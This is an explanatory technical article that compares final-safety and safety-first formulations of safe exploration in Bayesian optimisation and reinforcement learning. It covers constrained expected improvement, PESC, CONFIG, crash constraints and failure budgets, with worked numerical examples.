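# Two formulations of safe exploration: allowing unsafe trials or putting safety first, and what each costs

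## What is safe exploration, and what are the two ways to state the problem?

Safe exploration is the problem of learning by trial when some trials can do harm and the learner does not know in advance which ones. Physicians face it when they adjust an implanted electrode array for a patient with a spinal cord injury, because they can find out which stimulation patterns help only by applying them, and some patterns hurt. Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015) used this as one of their test problems in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*. Engineers who measure a combustion engine or a gas turbine must avoid operating points that could damage it. This problem motivated Schreiter, Nguyen-Tuong and colleagues (2015) in *Safe Exploration for Active Learning with Gaussian Processes*.

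Research on safe exploration comes from several fields with different vocabularies. Bayesian optimisation chooses slow or expensive trials one at a time, using a statistical model of the results so far. Reinforcement learning trains an agent to take sequences of actions that earn reward. Active learning chooses the measurements that give the most information about an unknown function. Researchers in these fields state the problem in two ways. The *final-safety formulation* allows unsafe trials as long as the learner identifies a near-optimal safe choice in the end. The *safety-first formulation* requires every trial to be safe with high probability, and the learner often finds out which choices are safe before looking for the best one.

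### The setting

The learner has a set of choices, such as recipes, doses or controller settings. Each choice has an unknown value, which should be as high as possible, and an unknown safety margin, which should not fall below zero. In each trial, the learner picks a choice and takes noisy measurements. It can base each pick on all earlier measurements.

The notation follows *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2019). The learner picks a choice $x$ from a set $D$. The objective is $f(x)$ and the safety constraint is $q(x) \ge 0$, so a trial with $q(x) < 0$ is a violation. Trial $t$ gives a reading $y_t = q(x_t) + \eta_t$, where $\eta_t$ is random noise, and the learner gets readings of $f$ in the same way. The constraint can also apply to the objective itself. Sui and colleagues required only that the reward $f(x)$ stay above a threshold $h$,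 which means $q(x) = f(x) - h$.

Safe exploration is impossible on these terms alone, and Turchetta and colleagues give two reasons. A learner that doesn't know where to begin may break the constraint on its first trial. And if neighbouring choices could behave entirely differently, measuring one would give no information about any other, so the learner could find out whether a new choice is safe only by trying it. Safety-first methods therefore assume that $q$ is smooth and that the learner starts with a *safe seed* $S_0$, one or more choices known to be safe. How large the seed must be depends on the method and on the shape of $q$. The algorithm in *Regret Bounds for Safe Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (2020) has stricter seed requirements than most, but for a linear constraint the number of seed points need only grow in proportion to the number of dimensions.

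### From measurements to confidence bounds

Researchers usually turn smoothness into predictions with a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model that predicts an unknown function's value at every point and gives an uncertainty for each prediction. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 110 studies on real hardware and found only one that used a different kind of model.

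The main ingredient is a kernel $k(x, x')$, a function that encodes how strongly the value at one choice should resemble the value at another. For the common kernels the resemblance fades with distance. Given $t$ measurements, the model predicts $q$ at any choice by

$$\mu_t(x) = k_t(x)^\top (K_t + \sigma_{\text{noise}}^2 I)^{-1} y_{1:t},$$

where $y_{1:t}$ lists the measurements, $k_t(x)$ lists the kernel values between $x$ and the measured choices, and $K_t$ holds the kernel values among the measured choices themselves. The prediction is thus a weighted sum of past readings. The model also gives a standard deviation $\sigma_t(x)$, which is small near measured choices and large far from them.

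Prediction and uncertainty together give a lower and an upper confidence bound:

$$l_t(x) = \mu_t(x) - \beta_t\,\sigma_t(x), \qquad u_t(x) = \mu_t(x) + \beta_t\,\sigma_t(x).$$

The factor $\beta_t$ sets how cautious the learner is. A choice enters the *certified safe set* $S_t$ once its lower bound is above zero, and the seed is in the set from the start. Suppose the model predicts a margin of 0.6 at some setting and $\beta_t = 2$. With a standard deviation of 0.2, the lower bound is 0.2, and the learner may try the setting. With a standard deviation of 0.4, the lower bound is −0.2, so the learner may not try it, even though the predicted margin is the same.

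Bottero, Luis and colleagues (2022), in *Information-Theoretic Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes*, define the set this way and show that, with probability at least $1 - \delta$, the true function lies between its bounds for all choices and all trials at once. With $\delta = 0.05$, a learner who stays inside the certified set has at least a 95% chance of completing the whole campaign without a violation. This is a much stronger guarantee than each trial being 95% safe on its own.

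"Safe with high probability" always means high probability according to the model, and the guarantee depends on $\beta_t$, which is usually set differently in practice than in theory. In the 2015 analysis by Sui and colleagues, the multiplier on the standard deviation is the square root of $2B + 300\,\gamma_t \log^3(t/\delta)$, where $B$ bounds the complexity of the unknown function and $\gamma_t$ measures how much $t$ trials can reveal about it. For the tenth trial, with $\delta = 0.05$ and $\gamma_t$ as low as 1, the multiplier exceeds 200, so almost nothing would pass the safety test. Turchetta and colleagues and Bottero and colleagues both rely on a later bound, from 2017, but as of 2026 Stenger and colleagues still describe the theoretical values as often conservative, and as dependent on a correct kernel and a complexity bound that someone has to know or estimate. Most applications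 fix the multiplier at 2 or 3, which often voids the proof. This may still produce cautious behaviour, but it can also fail, and their review cites one study that reported safety violations because the kernel's parameters were wrong.

### The two definitions

Let $\hat{x}$ be the choice that the learner settles on at the end, $\delta$ the tolerated probability of failure and $\varepsilon$ the tolerated shortfall in value. The final-safety formulation asks for

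$$\Pr\big(q(\hat{x}) \ge 0\big) \ge 1 - \delta \quad \text{and} \quad f(\hat{x}) \ge \max_{x:\, q(x) \ge 0} f(x) - \varepsilon.$$

It does not include the trials $x_1, x_2, \dots$. Gelbart, Snoek and Adams (2014) wrote the problem as a minimisation in *Bayesian Optimization with Unknown Constraints*. They left out the tolerance $\varepsilon$ but used the same kind of probabilistic constraint, which a solution must "ultimately" satisfy. Their example is a food company that wants the lowest-calorie cookie that at least 95% of tasters like. If people dislike a recipe, the company has used up a taste test but learned something about where the limit lies.

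The safety-first formulation puts the trials themselves under the constraint:

$$\Pr\big(q(x_t) \ge 0 \text{ for every } t\big) \ge 1 - \delta \quad \text{and} \quad f(\hat{x}) \ge \max_{x \in \bar{R}_\varepsilon(S_0)} f(x) - \varepsilon.$$

The second condition has also changed. Here $\bar{R}_\varepsilon(S_0)$ is the *reachable safe set*, meaning all choices that a learner could ever certify as safe from the seed without an unsafe trial, if it can learn the function only to within $\varepsilon$. Sui and colleagues chose this benchmark because no learner of that accuracy can establish that anything outside the set is safe. So a "near-optimal" result under one formulation need not match a "near-optimal" result under the other, because the first is compared with every safe choice and the second only with those in the reachable safe set.

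The meaning of "safe" also varies. In *Safe Learning and Optimization Techniques*, Kim, Allmendinger and López-Ibáñez (2021) separate feasibility constraints, whose violation has no serious consequences, from safety constraints, whose violation breaks equipment or kills someone. By that definition, the taste of a cookie is a feasibility constraint. Gelbart and colleagues recognised this difference. They wrote that nobody wants to find out which combinations of reagents explode by blowing up the laboratory, and they proposed giving the optimiser such a rule in advance.

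In reinforcement learning, the thing being chosen is a policy, a rule for picking actions, and a trial means running that policy. Yang, Zheng and Li (2026), in *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*, say the essential difference between safe exploration and safe reinforcement learning in general is that safe exploration requires every intermediate policy to be safe, as well as the final one. Safety-first formulations differ in what they require of each policy. Yang and colleagues require the system to respect the constraint at every future step. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, require the expected total cost of each episode to stay within a budget, so a single episode may exceed it.

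### How the literature draws the contrast

*Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning* (Turchetta and colleagues, 2019) introduced a method named GoOSE. In the reviews published by the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, Reviewer 3 divided earlier work into two groups. Some of it allowed unsafe exploration as long as the learner could identify a near-optimal safe point. The rest treated safe exploration as the sole objective and the search for the best point as "an afterthought". The reviewer judged the first approach "inappropriate" for many applications in which a live robot learns while it operates, and the second "simply inefficient".

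This is one reader's summary, written to explain what was new in one paper, and both verdicts need some qualification. The first applies to "many" reinforcement learning applications, not all. A robot that trains in a faithful simulator can crash without harm, and Yang and colleagues note that safe exploration is then unnecessary. The second verdict overstates what the earlier methods did. At every trial, SafeOpt, the algorithm of Sui and colleagues, considers both choices that might enlarge the certified set and choices that might be the best, and measures whichever is most uncertain, so finding the optimum is part of every trial. Turchetta and colleagues say more precisely that SafeOpt and a successor use exploration of the safe set as a *proxy* objective, and so may explore all of it when the task needs only a part.

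Seven years later, the review by Stenger and colleagues, from September 2026, draws a similar line between *constrained* and *safe* Bayesian optimisation. Constrained optimisation requires only the final solution to be feasible and explicitly accepts violations along the way, while safe optimisation requires all samples to be feasible as well. An intermediate variant allows a limited number of failures. The review illustrates both kinds with the overshoot of a controller (how far it swings past its target). They differ in whether a large overshoot during tuning matters, which depends on the machine. Stricker, Helleckes and colleagues (2026), in *A human-in-the-loop Bayesian optimization framework for constraint-aware bioprocess development*, likewise write that the two paradigms differ mainly in when feasibility or safety must hold.

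Neither of these 2026 papers makes mapping the safe region part of the definition. For the NeurIPS reviewer it was half of the contrast.

### Two questions, four cases

The reviewer's contrast merges two independent questions: whether the learner may make unsafe trials, and whether it is looking for the best choice or for a map of which choices are safe. Kim and colleagues had kept these questions separate in their 2021 survey. In their general definition, the goal may be to find an optimum, learn an unknown function or determine the boundary of the safe region, and the number of unsafe trials allowed, often zero, is set separately.

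The cookie company is allowed to make unsafe trials and wants the best recipe. A learner with the same freedom might instead want a map of where some quantity exceeds a threshold. *Active Learning for Level Set Estimation* (Gotovos and colleagues, 2013) considers a sensor that travels around a lake to map where the chlorophyll made by algae is above a threshold. The method keeps a confidence interval for every location and labels the location "above" or "below" once the interval lies on one side of the threshold, up to a small tolerance. It measures next wherever the label is most in doubt, and stops when every location has a label. Water on either side of the threshold is harmless to the sensor, so the method samples on both sides. Sui and colleagues ruled out methods of this type for their own problem because they sample on both sides.

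The learner's goal may also be to find out which choices are safe, or how a system behaves, while staying safe itself. Bottero and colleagues have no objective $f$. Among the choices certified as safe, their method measures the one that reveals most about the safety of some other choice, which may be anywhere in the space of choices. Yang and colleagues look for the largest zone of states and actions within which a system can remain safe indefinitely, because a policy confined to a tiny zone cannot accomplish anything. Schreiter and colleagues have a similar goal, but they learn how the engine behaves and treat safety as a condition on the measurements.

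The remaining combination, which the reviewer's two groups leave out, is to forbid unsafe trials and still aim only at the optimum. GoOSE is one example, since it investigates the safety of a choice only after an optimiser has proposed that choice. A more recent example is SOOPER, which Wendl and colleagues published in January 2026. It starts with a conservative policy that is safe but mediocre. In each episode it runs a more ambitious policy and adds up the cost so far. Once that total plus a pessimistic estimate of the cost still to come reaches the budget, it switches to the conservative policy. SOOPER has no separate mapping phase, and the set of safe policies grows as a by-product of the search for reward, as the model improves. Wendl and colleagues criticise a predecessor that explores without regard to reward, because it may perform poorly while it explores. The method in *Safe Stochastic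 Explorer* (2026) also aims for a target. It takes measurements at certified states close to the uncertified ones that look most useful for reaching the target, and goes to the target as soon as the target is certified.

| | Target: the best choice | Target: a map |
|---|---|---|
| **Unsafe trials allowed** | Gelbart and colleagues: low-calorie cookies | Gotovos and colleagues: algae in a lake |
| **Unsafe trials forbidden** | Turchetta and colleagues; Wendl and colleagues; *Safe Stochastic Explorer* | Bottero and colleagues; Yang and colleagues; Schreiter and colleagues |

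Some methods fit both categories in the bottom row, because they map the safe region in order to find the optimum. SafeOpt does both at once. Others work in stages, an approach that is still used. The algorithm in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (September 2026) devotes its whole first phase to exploring safety. The agent starts to pursue reward only after the largest remaining uncertainty in the certified region drops below a limit that the user sets.

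The reviewer therefore uses "inappropriate" to object to permitting unsafe trials and "inefficient" to object to mapping more than the task needs. A method can avoid both problems, at least in principle.

### What "recoverable" means

The final-safety formulation accepts unsafe trials as long as a safe optimum remains recoverable, meaning that the learner can still identify a near-optimal safe choice from its data. The formula for final safety has no term for damage or whether it can be repaired. It treats a trial that injures a patient the same as one that wastes an afternoon, provided the final choice is right. The formulation does assume that learning can continue after a violation. If a violation destroys the only prototype, no further measurements are possible, and the learner may be unable to identify the safe optimum.

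In reinforcement learning, "recover" can also mean getting back from a state. Sui and colleagues describe earlier work in which an agent may follow only policies that let it recover in this sense from any state it visits. Kim and colleagues call this property *returnability* and pair it with *reachability*, the requirement that the agent can arrive at a state without passing through unsafe ones. A rover at the bottom of a crater, for example, may be undamaged but unable to return. Returnability restricts where an agent may go during learning, so it belongs with safety-first methods. It is not a concern in problems like the cookie recipe, where one trial does not limit which trial can come next.

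### A running example

An invented example helps compare the two formulations. A machine has one dial, with settings from 0 to 10. It is safe from 0 to 4 and from 7 to 9, and it violates the safety constraint at all other settings. In the lower safe range, the objective is highest at setting 3, where its value is 5. In the upper safe range, it is highest at setting 8, where its value is 8. At the start, the operator knows only that setting 1, the safe seed, is safe.

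The gap in the middle is deliberate, and real systems can have one. *Causal Online Learning of Safe Regions in Cloud Radio Access Networks* (2026) studies how to find the safe operating region of a mobile network. The exact problem is generally intractable, partly because the region may consist of separate pieces.

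## How do methods that allow unsafe trials find a safe optimum?

In the running example, the better of the two safe ranges lies beyond the unsafe settings between 4 and 7. The final-safety formulation lets the operator try those settings, but the operator must still choose which doubtful ones to try, because trials are expensive even when a violation does no damage. Bayesian optimisation makes this choice with an *acquisition function*, which uses the current model to give every setting a score. The operator tries the setting with the highest score next, and the computer updates the model with the result.

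### Expected improvement with constraints

A popular score multiplies two numbers: the improvement that a trial would bring on average, and the probability that the choice is safe.

The first number needs something to improve on. Let $f^+$ be the highest predicted objective among the choices that the model already rates as safe with probability at least $1-\delta$. A trial at $x$ improves on it by $f(x) - f^+$ if that is positive, and by nothing otherwise. With a Gaussian process the average has a closed form:

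$$\mathrm{EI}(x) = \mathbb{E}\big[\max(0, f(x) - f^+)\big] = \sigma(x)\big[z\,\Phi(z) + \phi(z)\big], \qquad z = \frac{\mu(x) - f^+}{\sigma(x)},$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the model's prediction and standard deviation for the objective, and $\Phi$ and $\phi$ are the cumulative distribution and the density of the standard normal distribution. Suppose $f^+ = 5$. A setting with a predicted value of 5.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5 has an expected improvement of 0.54. A setting with a predicted value of only 5.0 but a standard deviation of 2 has 0.80. The second setting might turn out far better than 5, and a bad result there costs no more than the trial.

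The second number comes from the model of the safety constraint. If that model predicts a margin $\mu_q(x)$ with standard deviation $\sigma_q(x)$, the probability of safety is $\Phi(\mu_q(x)/\sigma_q(x))$. The score is the product,

$$a(x) = \mathrm{EI}(x)\cdot\Pr\big(q(x) \ge 0\big),$$

with one probability factor per constraint if there are several independent ones.

For example, if point A has an expected improvement of 1.0 and is safe with probability 0.9, it scores 0.9. If point B has an expected improvement of 4.0 and is safe with probability 0.3, it scores 1.2. The method tries B, although B will probably violate the constraint. It would choose B over A as long as B's probability of being safe was above 0.225.

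The product is the correct average gain from one trial if a violation yields no improvement and does no other harm. Expected improvement with constraints makes this assumption, so it gives violations no penalty. If each violation instead carries a penalty $c$, in the units of the objective, the average gain is $0.9 - 0.1c$ for A and $1.2 - 0.7c$ for B, so A is the better trial when $c$ exceeds 0.5.

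If B is unsafe, the negative reading lowers the probability of safety at B and at its neighbours. If B's probability falls to 0.05, its score drops to 0.2 and A is tried next. The method learns where the safety limit lies from these readings, although no trial is chosen for that purpose. The final recommendation follows a stricter rule than the trials: it is the choice with the best predicted objective among those that are safe with probability at least $1-\delta$. B, at 30%, would not qualify.

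At the start there may be no choice that qualifies, and then $f^+$ does not exist. In that case, Gelbart and colleagues drop the first factor and try whatever is most likely to be safe. They defend this seemingly short-sighted rule by pointing out that every choice is actually either safe or not. Repeated trials in one region will therefore either confirm that it is safe or lower its probability of being safe until another region looks better.

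The rule predates the machine-learning literature on it. In *Predictive Entropy Search for Bayesian Optimization with Unknown Constraints*, Hernández-Lobato, Gelbart and colleagues (2015) trace it to a 1998 paper by Schonlau, Welch and Jones. They say that Snoek (in his 2013 thesis), Gelbart and colleagues (2014) and Gardner and colleagues (2014) later developed it independently.

On a standard two-dimensional test function with a disk-shaped constraint, Gelbart and colleagues measured the objective 33 times and the constraint 17 times. They found a valid solution with a value of 0.48, compared with the true minimum of 0.40. They also compared their method with a simpler one that ignores the constraint and records a very bad objective value for every violation. The simpler method did worse, both in tuning a neural network and in fitting a topic model (a statistical model that sorts documents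 by theme). A Gaussian process assumes that neighbouring choices have similar values, and the artificial bad values create sudden jumps that it cannot fit.

### Information instead of improvement

Expected improvement discourages exploration when the objective and the constraint are measured separately. In the cookie example, a short calculation gives a recipe's calories, but measuring its taste requires a panel of people. Neither measurement alone can show that an unfamiliar recipe is the new best, because a low-calorie recipe might taste bad and a tasty one might have too many calories. Each therefore has an expected improvement of about zero, so the method never tries unfamiliar recipes. Gelbart and colleagues called this a chicken-and-egg problem and got around it by first using the usual product to pick the recipe, then using a second rule to pick what to measure. *A General Framework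 for Constrained Bayesian Optimization using Information-based Search* (2015) makes the more general point that scores designed for joint measurements cannot make an optimal suggestion when only some of the functions are measured.

Predictive entropy search with constraints, or PESC, is the alternative that Hernández-Lobato and colleagues proposed. It scores a trial by how much the trial should reveal about the location $x_\star$ of the best safe choice. The data so far leave a probability distribution over $x_\star$, and the entropy $H$ of that distribution measures how spread out it is. The score is the expected drop in entropy:

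$$\alpha(x) = H[x_\star \mid \mathcal{D}] - \mathbb{E}_y\, H[x_\star \mid \mathcal{D} \cup (x, y)],$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the data and $y$ the result of the trial. Nobody can compute this directly. An identity from information theory lets the two unknowns trade places, which gives

$$\alpha(x) = H[y \mid \mathcal{D}, x] - \mathbb{E}_{x_\star} H[y \mid \mathcal{D}, x, x_\star].$$

The first term is how uncertain the result at $x$ is now, and the second is how uncertain it would still be if we knew where the optimum was. To estimate the second term, the method draws random versions of the objective and the constraint that agree with the data, finds the best safe choice in each version, and calculates how much knowing that choice would narrow the prediction at $x$. A trial scores highly when its result depends strongly on where the optimum is.

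This changes the value of a trial in a region that is almost certainly unsafe. Under expected improvement with constraints, such a trial scores close to zero because an unsafe choice cannot become the new best. Under PESC it can still score well, because measuring the constraint just outside the limit helps locate the limit, and the optimum is often close to it. PESC also needs no $f^+$, so it works the same way before anyone has found a safe choice. Its score is a sum of one term for the objective and one for each constraint. This removes the cookie problem, because the computer can compare the terms and measure whichever function has the largest one.

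In one test, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues tuned 12 parameters of a neural network that had to classify handwritten digits in under 2 milliseconds. In each of five runs, they took each method's recommendation after 50 trials and evaluated it ten more times. The average error was 7.0% for PESC and 49% for expected improvement with constraints. They scored a violation as 100% error, so the second figure may reflect recommendations that were too slow as much as poor classifiers. In a second test, on tuning a statistical sampler, PESC did slightly better, but the results were very noisy. The researchers also concede that PESC is hard to implement and prone to numerical instability.

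More than a decade later, neither method has replaced the other. In their 2026 review, Stenger and colleagues report that expected improvement with constraints is used on a computer-controlled (CNC) machine and a four-legged robot, but warn that it needs modification when measurements are noisy. As a remedy, they suggest constrained max-value entropy search, a relative of PESC that gathers information about the *value* of the optimum instead of its location.

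### Bounds on regret and on total violation

Neither score comes with a limit on how much violation a run will accumulate. Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Constrained Efficient Global Optimization of Expensive Black-box Functions*, proved one for a simpler method named CONFIG. It picks the choice with the best optimistic value among all choices that could still be safe:

$$x_t = \arg\max_x\, u^f_t(x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad u^q_t(x) \ge 0,$$

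where $u^f_t$ and $u^q_t$ are the upper confidence bounds of the objective and the constraint. (The original minimises, with the signs reversed.) The certified safe set uses the lower bound of $q$, so CONFIG differs from a safety-first method in which end of the interval has to be above zero. With $\beta_t = 2$, a setting with a predicted margin of −0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.4 has an upper bound of 0.2. CONFIG may try it, although the model predicts a clear violation.

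The proof takes only a few steps. Suppose the true functions lie within their bounds, which holds with probability at least $1-\delta$ for all choices and trials at once. The best safe choice then always passes the optimistic test, so the value $u^f_t(x_t)$ is at least the true optimum $f^\star$. The true value $f(x_t)$ lies somewhere in the same interval, so it falls short of $f^\star$ by at most the interval's width, $2\beta_t\sigma_{t-1}(x_t)$. The constraint works the same way. Its upper bound at $x_t$ is at least zero, so the true margin can be negative by at most one interval width. A bad trial is therefore possible only where the model was uncertain, and the trial itself reduces that uncertainty. Adding up the widths over $T$ trials gives

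$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \max\big(0, f^\star - f(x_t)\big) \le 4\beta^f_T\sqrt{(T+2)\,\gamma^f_T}, \qquad \sum_{t=1}^{T} \max\big(0, -q(x_t)\big) \le 4\beta^q_T\sqrt{(T+2)\,\gamma^q_T},$$

where $\gamma_T$ again measures how much $T$ trials can reveal about the function. The left-hand sum is the cumulative regret and the right-hand one is the total violation. For the squared exponential kernel, a common choice that assumes very smooth functions, both grow at most like $(\log T)^{d+1}\sqrt{T}$ in $d$ dimensions. That is slower than $T$, so the average regret and the average violation per trial tend to zero.

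The ratio $(\log T)^{d+1}/\sqrt{T}$ tends to zero as $T$ grows, but it rises first. It starts falling after about 55 trials in one dimension and only after about 1.2 million in six. A typical application allows only a few dozen trials, so the theorem is reassuring about the long run but does not predict how much damage those trials will do.

Total violation also measures severity rather than frequency, so a hundred violations of 0.01 add up to the same total as one violation of 1. It is still stricter than the measure in some earlier work, which Xu and colleagues criticise for adding up signed constraint values. A very safe trial can then cancel a severe violation.

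This theorem also does not guarantee the safe final answer that the final-safety formulation requires. A second theorem shows that at least one of the $T$ trials comes close to the optimum with little violation, but it does not identify that trial, and the violation may not be zero. Anyone who needs $q(\hat{x}) \ge 0$ still has to choose the final answer by a cautious rule like the one above.

Xu and colleagues tested CONFIG on 48 problems drawn at random from a Gaussian process. Its regret and violation were about the same as those of expected improvement with constraints. SafeOpt had almost no violations, but its cumulative regret grew almost in proportion to the number of trials, because it could get stuck at a local optimum. On some of their other test problems, the best choice lay in the same safe area as the starting point, and SafeOpt found it sooner than CONFIG, which may have used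 trials on the rest of the space. CONFIG can also report that a problem has no solution. If the upper bound of $q$ is negative everywhere, no choice can be safe. On 50 deliberately impossible problems, CONFIG reported this after 16.3 trials on average.

In 2023, Xu and colleagues listed expected improvement with constraints as having no guarantees. *Convergence Rates of Constrained Expected Improvement* (2025) has since proved upper bounds on its simple regret, which counts only the best valid solution found so far, so these bounds do not limit violations along the way. Other papers extend cumulative regret bounds to new settings. *No-Regret Constrained Bayesian Optimization of Noisy and Expensive Hybrid Models* (2023) bounds both regret and violation for models that further transform the output of a Gaussian process, and *Constrained Multi-objective Bayesian Optimization through Optimistic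 Constraints Estimation* (2024) uses the same optimistic test for problems with several competing objectives.

### What an unsafe trial has to be like

These methods need no safe seed, and CONFIG doesn't even need the problem to have a solution. But they make three assumptions about violations.

These methods suit problems where an unsafe trial can do only limited harm. The score of point B contains no term for damage, and CONFIG's theorem bounds the sum of the violations, so one violation can be large if the others are small. *Excursion Search for Constrained Bayesian Optimization under a Limited Budget of Failures* (Marco, von Rohr and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of tuning an industrial drill to work faster. A few settings might break drill bits, but the faster machine is worth the loss.

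An unsafe trial also has to return information, or the method could keep repeating the same mistake. PESC and CONFIG both update their models with a reading of $q$ at the unsafe choice, which shows how far past the limit the trial went. A reading of −0.1 suggests that a safe choice may be close by, whereas −5 suggests that a wide area is unsafe.

Finally, learning has to be able to continue after an unsafe trial. It can't if the trial destroys the prototype. Lesser damage can also undermine learning in a way that is harder to notice, because the machine has changed and later readings are no longer comparable with earlier ones.

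Real equipment often satisfies these assumptions only partly. Researchers have developed separate methods for two common cases, one where a crash cuts off the measurement and one where only a limited number of failures is tolerable.

### Crash constraints

When a walking robot falls over, the experiment usually ends before producing a usable measurement. Stenger and colleagues call this a setting with *crash constraints*, where a successful trial returns measurements but a failed one shows only that it failed. Roboticists have often given every crash the same bad score. This brings back the sharp drops in the score that a Gaussian process cannot fit, and someone has to decide how bad the score should be.

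Marco, Baumann and colleagues (2020), in *Robot Learning with Crash Constraints*, changed the model of the constraint instead. They consider cases in which a crash occurs when a measurable quantity $g(x)$ exceeds an unknown limit $c$, so that $q(x) = c - g(x)$. A successful trial gives a reading of $g(x)$ and shows that it is below $c$. A crash shows only that $g(x)$ is above $c$, and the model treats all values above $c$ as equally compatible with the crash. The computer estimates $c$ along with the model's other parameters, requiring $c$ to be higher than every reading from a successful trial. The rest of the method is the same as expected improvement with constraints.

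Solo, a light four-legged robot, had to jump as high as possible. High jumps need a lot of current. If the motors together draw too much, the voltage drops, the control boards shut everything down and the robot crashes. The method tuned four controller gains in 50 trials, without knowing the current limit. Ten of the crashes fell in one corner of the search space, where the gains were highest. The best jump came at trial 26, close to this corner. It averaged 0.784 metres over ten repeats, compared with 0.65 metres for the best jump after careful manual tuning. Measured from the robot's resting height of 0.25 metres, it was about 34% higher.

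The estimated current limit was 112.34 amperes, and the best jump drew about 104.5. A cautious engineer who had set the limit at 100 amperes would have ruled out that jump. The estimate is less certain than its two decimals suggest, because the method always places it above the highest successful reading and the robot experiment had no independent value to check it against. In simulations, where Marco and colleagues knew the true limit, the estimates were off by about 5% of the constraint's range and tended to be slightly too high, which is the unsafe direction for a safety limit.

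The simulations also indicate how much information is lost when a trial crashes. The researchers compared against ordinary expected improvement with constraints, which was given the limit and received a full reading of the constraint even after a violation. They gave each method 100 trials and repeated every experiment 100 times.

| Share of trials that were safe | 2 dimensions | 6 dimensions | 10 dimensions |
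|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed high penalty for a crash | 70% | 65% | 53% |
| Crash model, limit unknown | 79% | 69% | 78% |
| Full readings, limit known | 75% | 48% | 93% |
| SafeOpt | 100% | not computed | not computed |

The crash model had more safe trials and lower regret than the penalty in every case. Full readings gave lower regret than the crash model in 2 and 10 dimensions, as expected. In 6 dimensions, the crash model had more safe trials and lower regret despite using less information, which suggests that the extra readings matter less than how aggressively a method explores. SafeOpt had no violations, but it never left the safe region where it started. The researchers could not run it in 6 or 10 dimensions because its computations grow too quickly with the number of dimensions.

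Stenger and colleagues list several other ways of handling crashes that are now in use. One is to train a classifier to predict whether a trial will succeed or fail. A simpler method is to add an artificial, pessimistic data point wherever a crash occurred. The point's value is based on the model's own predictions, so it avoids the abrupt change that a fixed penalty creates.

### Failure budgets

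A laboratory with five spare prototypes can tolerate a limited number of failures. *Are Evolutionary Algorithms Safe Optimizers?* (Kim, Allmendinger and López-Ibáñez, 2022) defines a *safety budget* for such cases, which is the largest number $n$ of unsafe trials allowed in a run. The run ends when either the trials or the budget runs out. Setting $n = 0$ allows no violations, as in the safety-first formulation, and setting $n$ to the total number of trials removes the limit.

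With a budget of failures, a good method should judge a risky trial by how many failures are left and how much time remains to use what the trial reveals. Expected improvement with constraints ignores both, and would try point B even with its last prototype. SafeOpt errs in the other direction by leaving the budget unused.

The method of Marco and colleagues adjusts its caution as it goes. It keeps a required probability of safety, $\rho_t$, which moves between 0.01 (almost anything goes) and 0.99. While $\rho_t$ is at most 0.5, the method weighs promise against probability of safety, much as expected improvement with constraints does, and may jump to distant regions. Above 0.5 it considers only choices that are safe with probability at least $\rho_t$. The adjustment works on the transformed value $z_t = \Phi^{-1}(\rho_t)$, which changes after each trial as follows:

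$$z_{t+1} - z_t = \frac{F_t}{b_t}\,\big(z_{\text{safe}} - z_t\big) + \frac{b_t}{2m_t}\,\big(z_{\text{risk}} - z_t\big).$$

Here $F_t$ is 1 after a failure and 0 otherwise, $b_t$ is the number of failures still allowed, and $m_t$ is the number of trials left. The values $z_{\text{safe}}$ and $z_{\text{risk}}$ correspond to 0.99 and 0.01. The first term makes the method more cautious after a failure, especially when few more failures are allowed. The second term gradually makes it less cautious again, and does so faster when many failures are still allowed relative to the number of trials left.

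Suppose the requirement $\rho_t$ is 0.30 with 50 trials left. If the last trial failed and eight more failures are allowed, the requirement rises to about 0.38 and the method keeps taking risks. If only two more are allowed, it rises to about 0.81 and the method returns to regions it already knows. If the last trial succeeded and two failures are still allowed, the requirement falls slightly, to 0.29. Once no more failures are allowed, it stays at 0.99 until the end.

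Marco and colleagues ran their main comparison on a six-dimensional test function with many separate unsafe areas. They used 100 trials, a budget of 10 failures and 50 repetitions, and stopped the rival methods when the failure budget ran out.

| Method | Final regret (mean ± standard deviation) | Share of safe trials |
|---|---|---|
| Budget-aware search | 0.09 ± 0.14 | 90% |
| PESC | 0.14 ± 0.22 | 61% |
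| Expected improvement with constraints | 0.33 ± 0.35 | 68% |

The budget-aware method clearly beats expected improvement, but its advantage over PESC is less certain, because a difference of 0.05 across 50 repetitions is only about 1.4 times its standard error. Both gaps are also partly due to the rivals having used up their allowed failures early, which left them fewer trials in which to improve. The comparison is fair if the budget is real, but it doesn't show that the budget-aware method picks better individual trials. In ten dimensions all three methods did badly, with final regrets between 0.70 and 0.75, and even the budget-aware search was safe in only 28% of its trials.

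The method also aims to stay within the failure budget but can exceed it, because the 0.99 safety requirement applies to each trial separately. If the allowed failures are used up and 90 trials remain, each exactly 99% safe, the chance of completing them all without another failure is only about 40%. Most trials will be safer than the minimum, but someone with no spare prototypes left should stop or switch to a method that controls the risk of the whole run.

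Counting failures makes sense when each one costs about the same, such as the price of a drill bit. When severity varies, a budget can limit the total violation instead, so that a slight overshoot uses up less of the budget than a severe one. Xu and colleagues describe a group of methods that do this, including VABO, a "violation-aware" method for tuning control systems that some of the same researchers published in 2022.

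### Crossing the gap in the running example

Suppose the operator of the machine with one dial uses expected improvement with constraints and has so far tried settings 1 and 3. The best safe value is 5, at setting 3. At setting 3.5, the model predicts 4.9 with a standard deviation of 0.3 and a 95% chance of safety, which gives a score of 0.07. For settings from 6 upwards, far from the data, it predicts 3 with a standard deviation of 4 and a 50% chance of safety. The expected improvement there is 0.79 and the score is 0.40, more than five times the score at 3.5, so the method next tries a setting outside the safe range.

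All the distant settings score the same, so chance decides which one the method tries first. Suppose it tries 6. That is a violation, and the reading lowers the estimated probability that nearby settings are safe. The method next tries 10, the setting furthest from any reading, which is also a violation. Setting 8 now lies between two unsafe readings. If the model gives it a 35% chance of being safe and its predicted objective has not changed, its score is 0.28, still well above 0.07. The method tries 8, finds it safe and measures a value of 8. It may need one or two more readings there before the model rates the setting as safe with probability $1-\delta$, at which point the method recommends it. The operator has gained 3 units over the best setting in the lower range, with two violations along the way.

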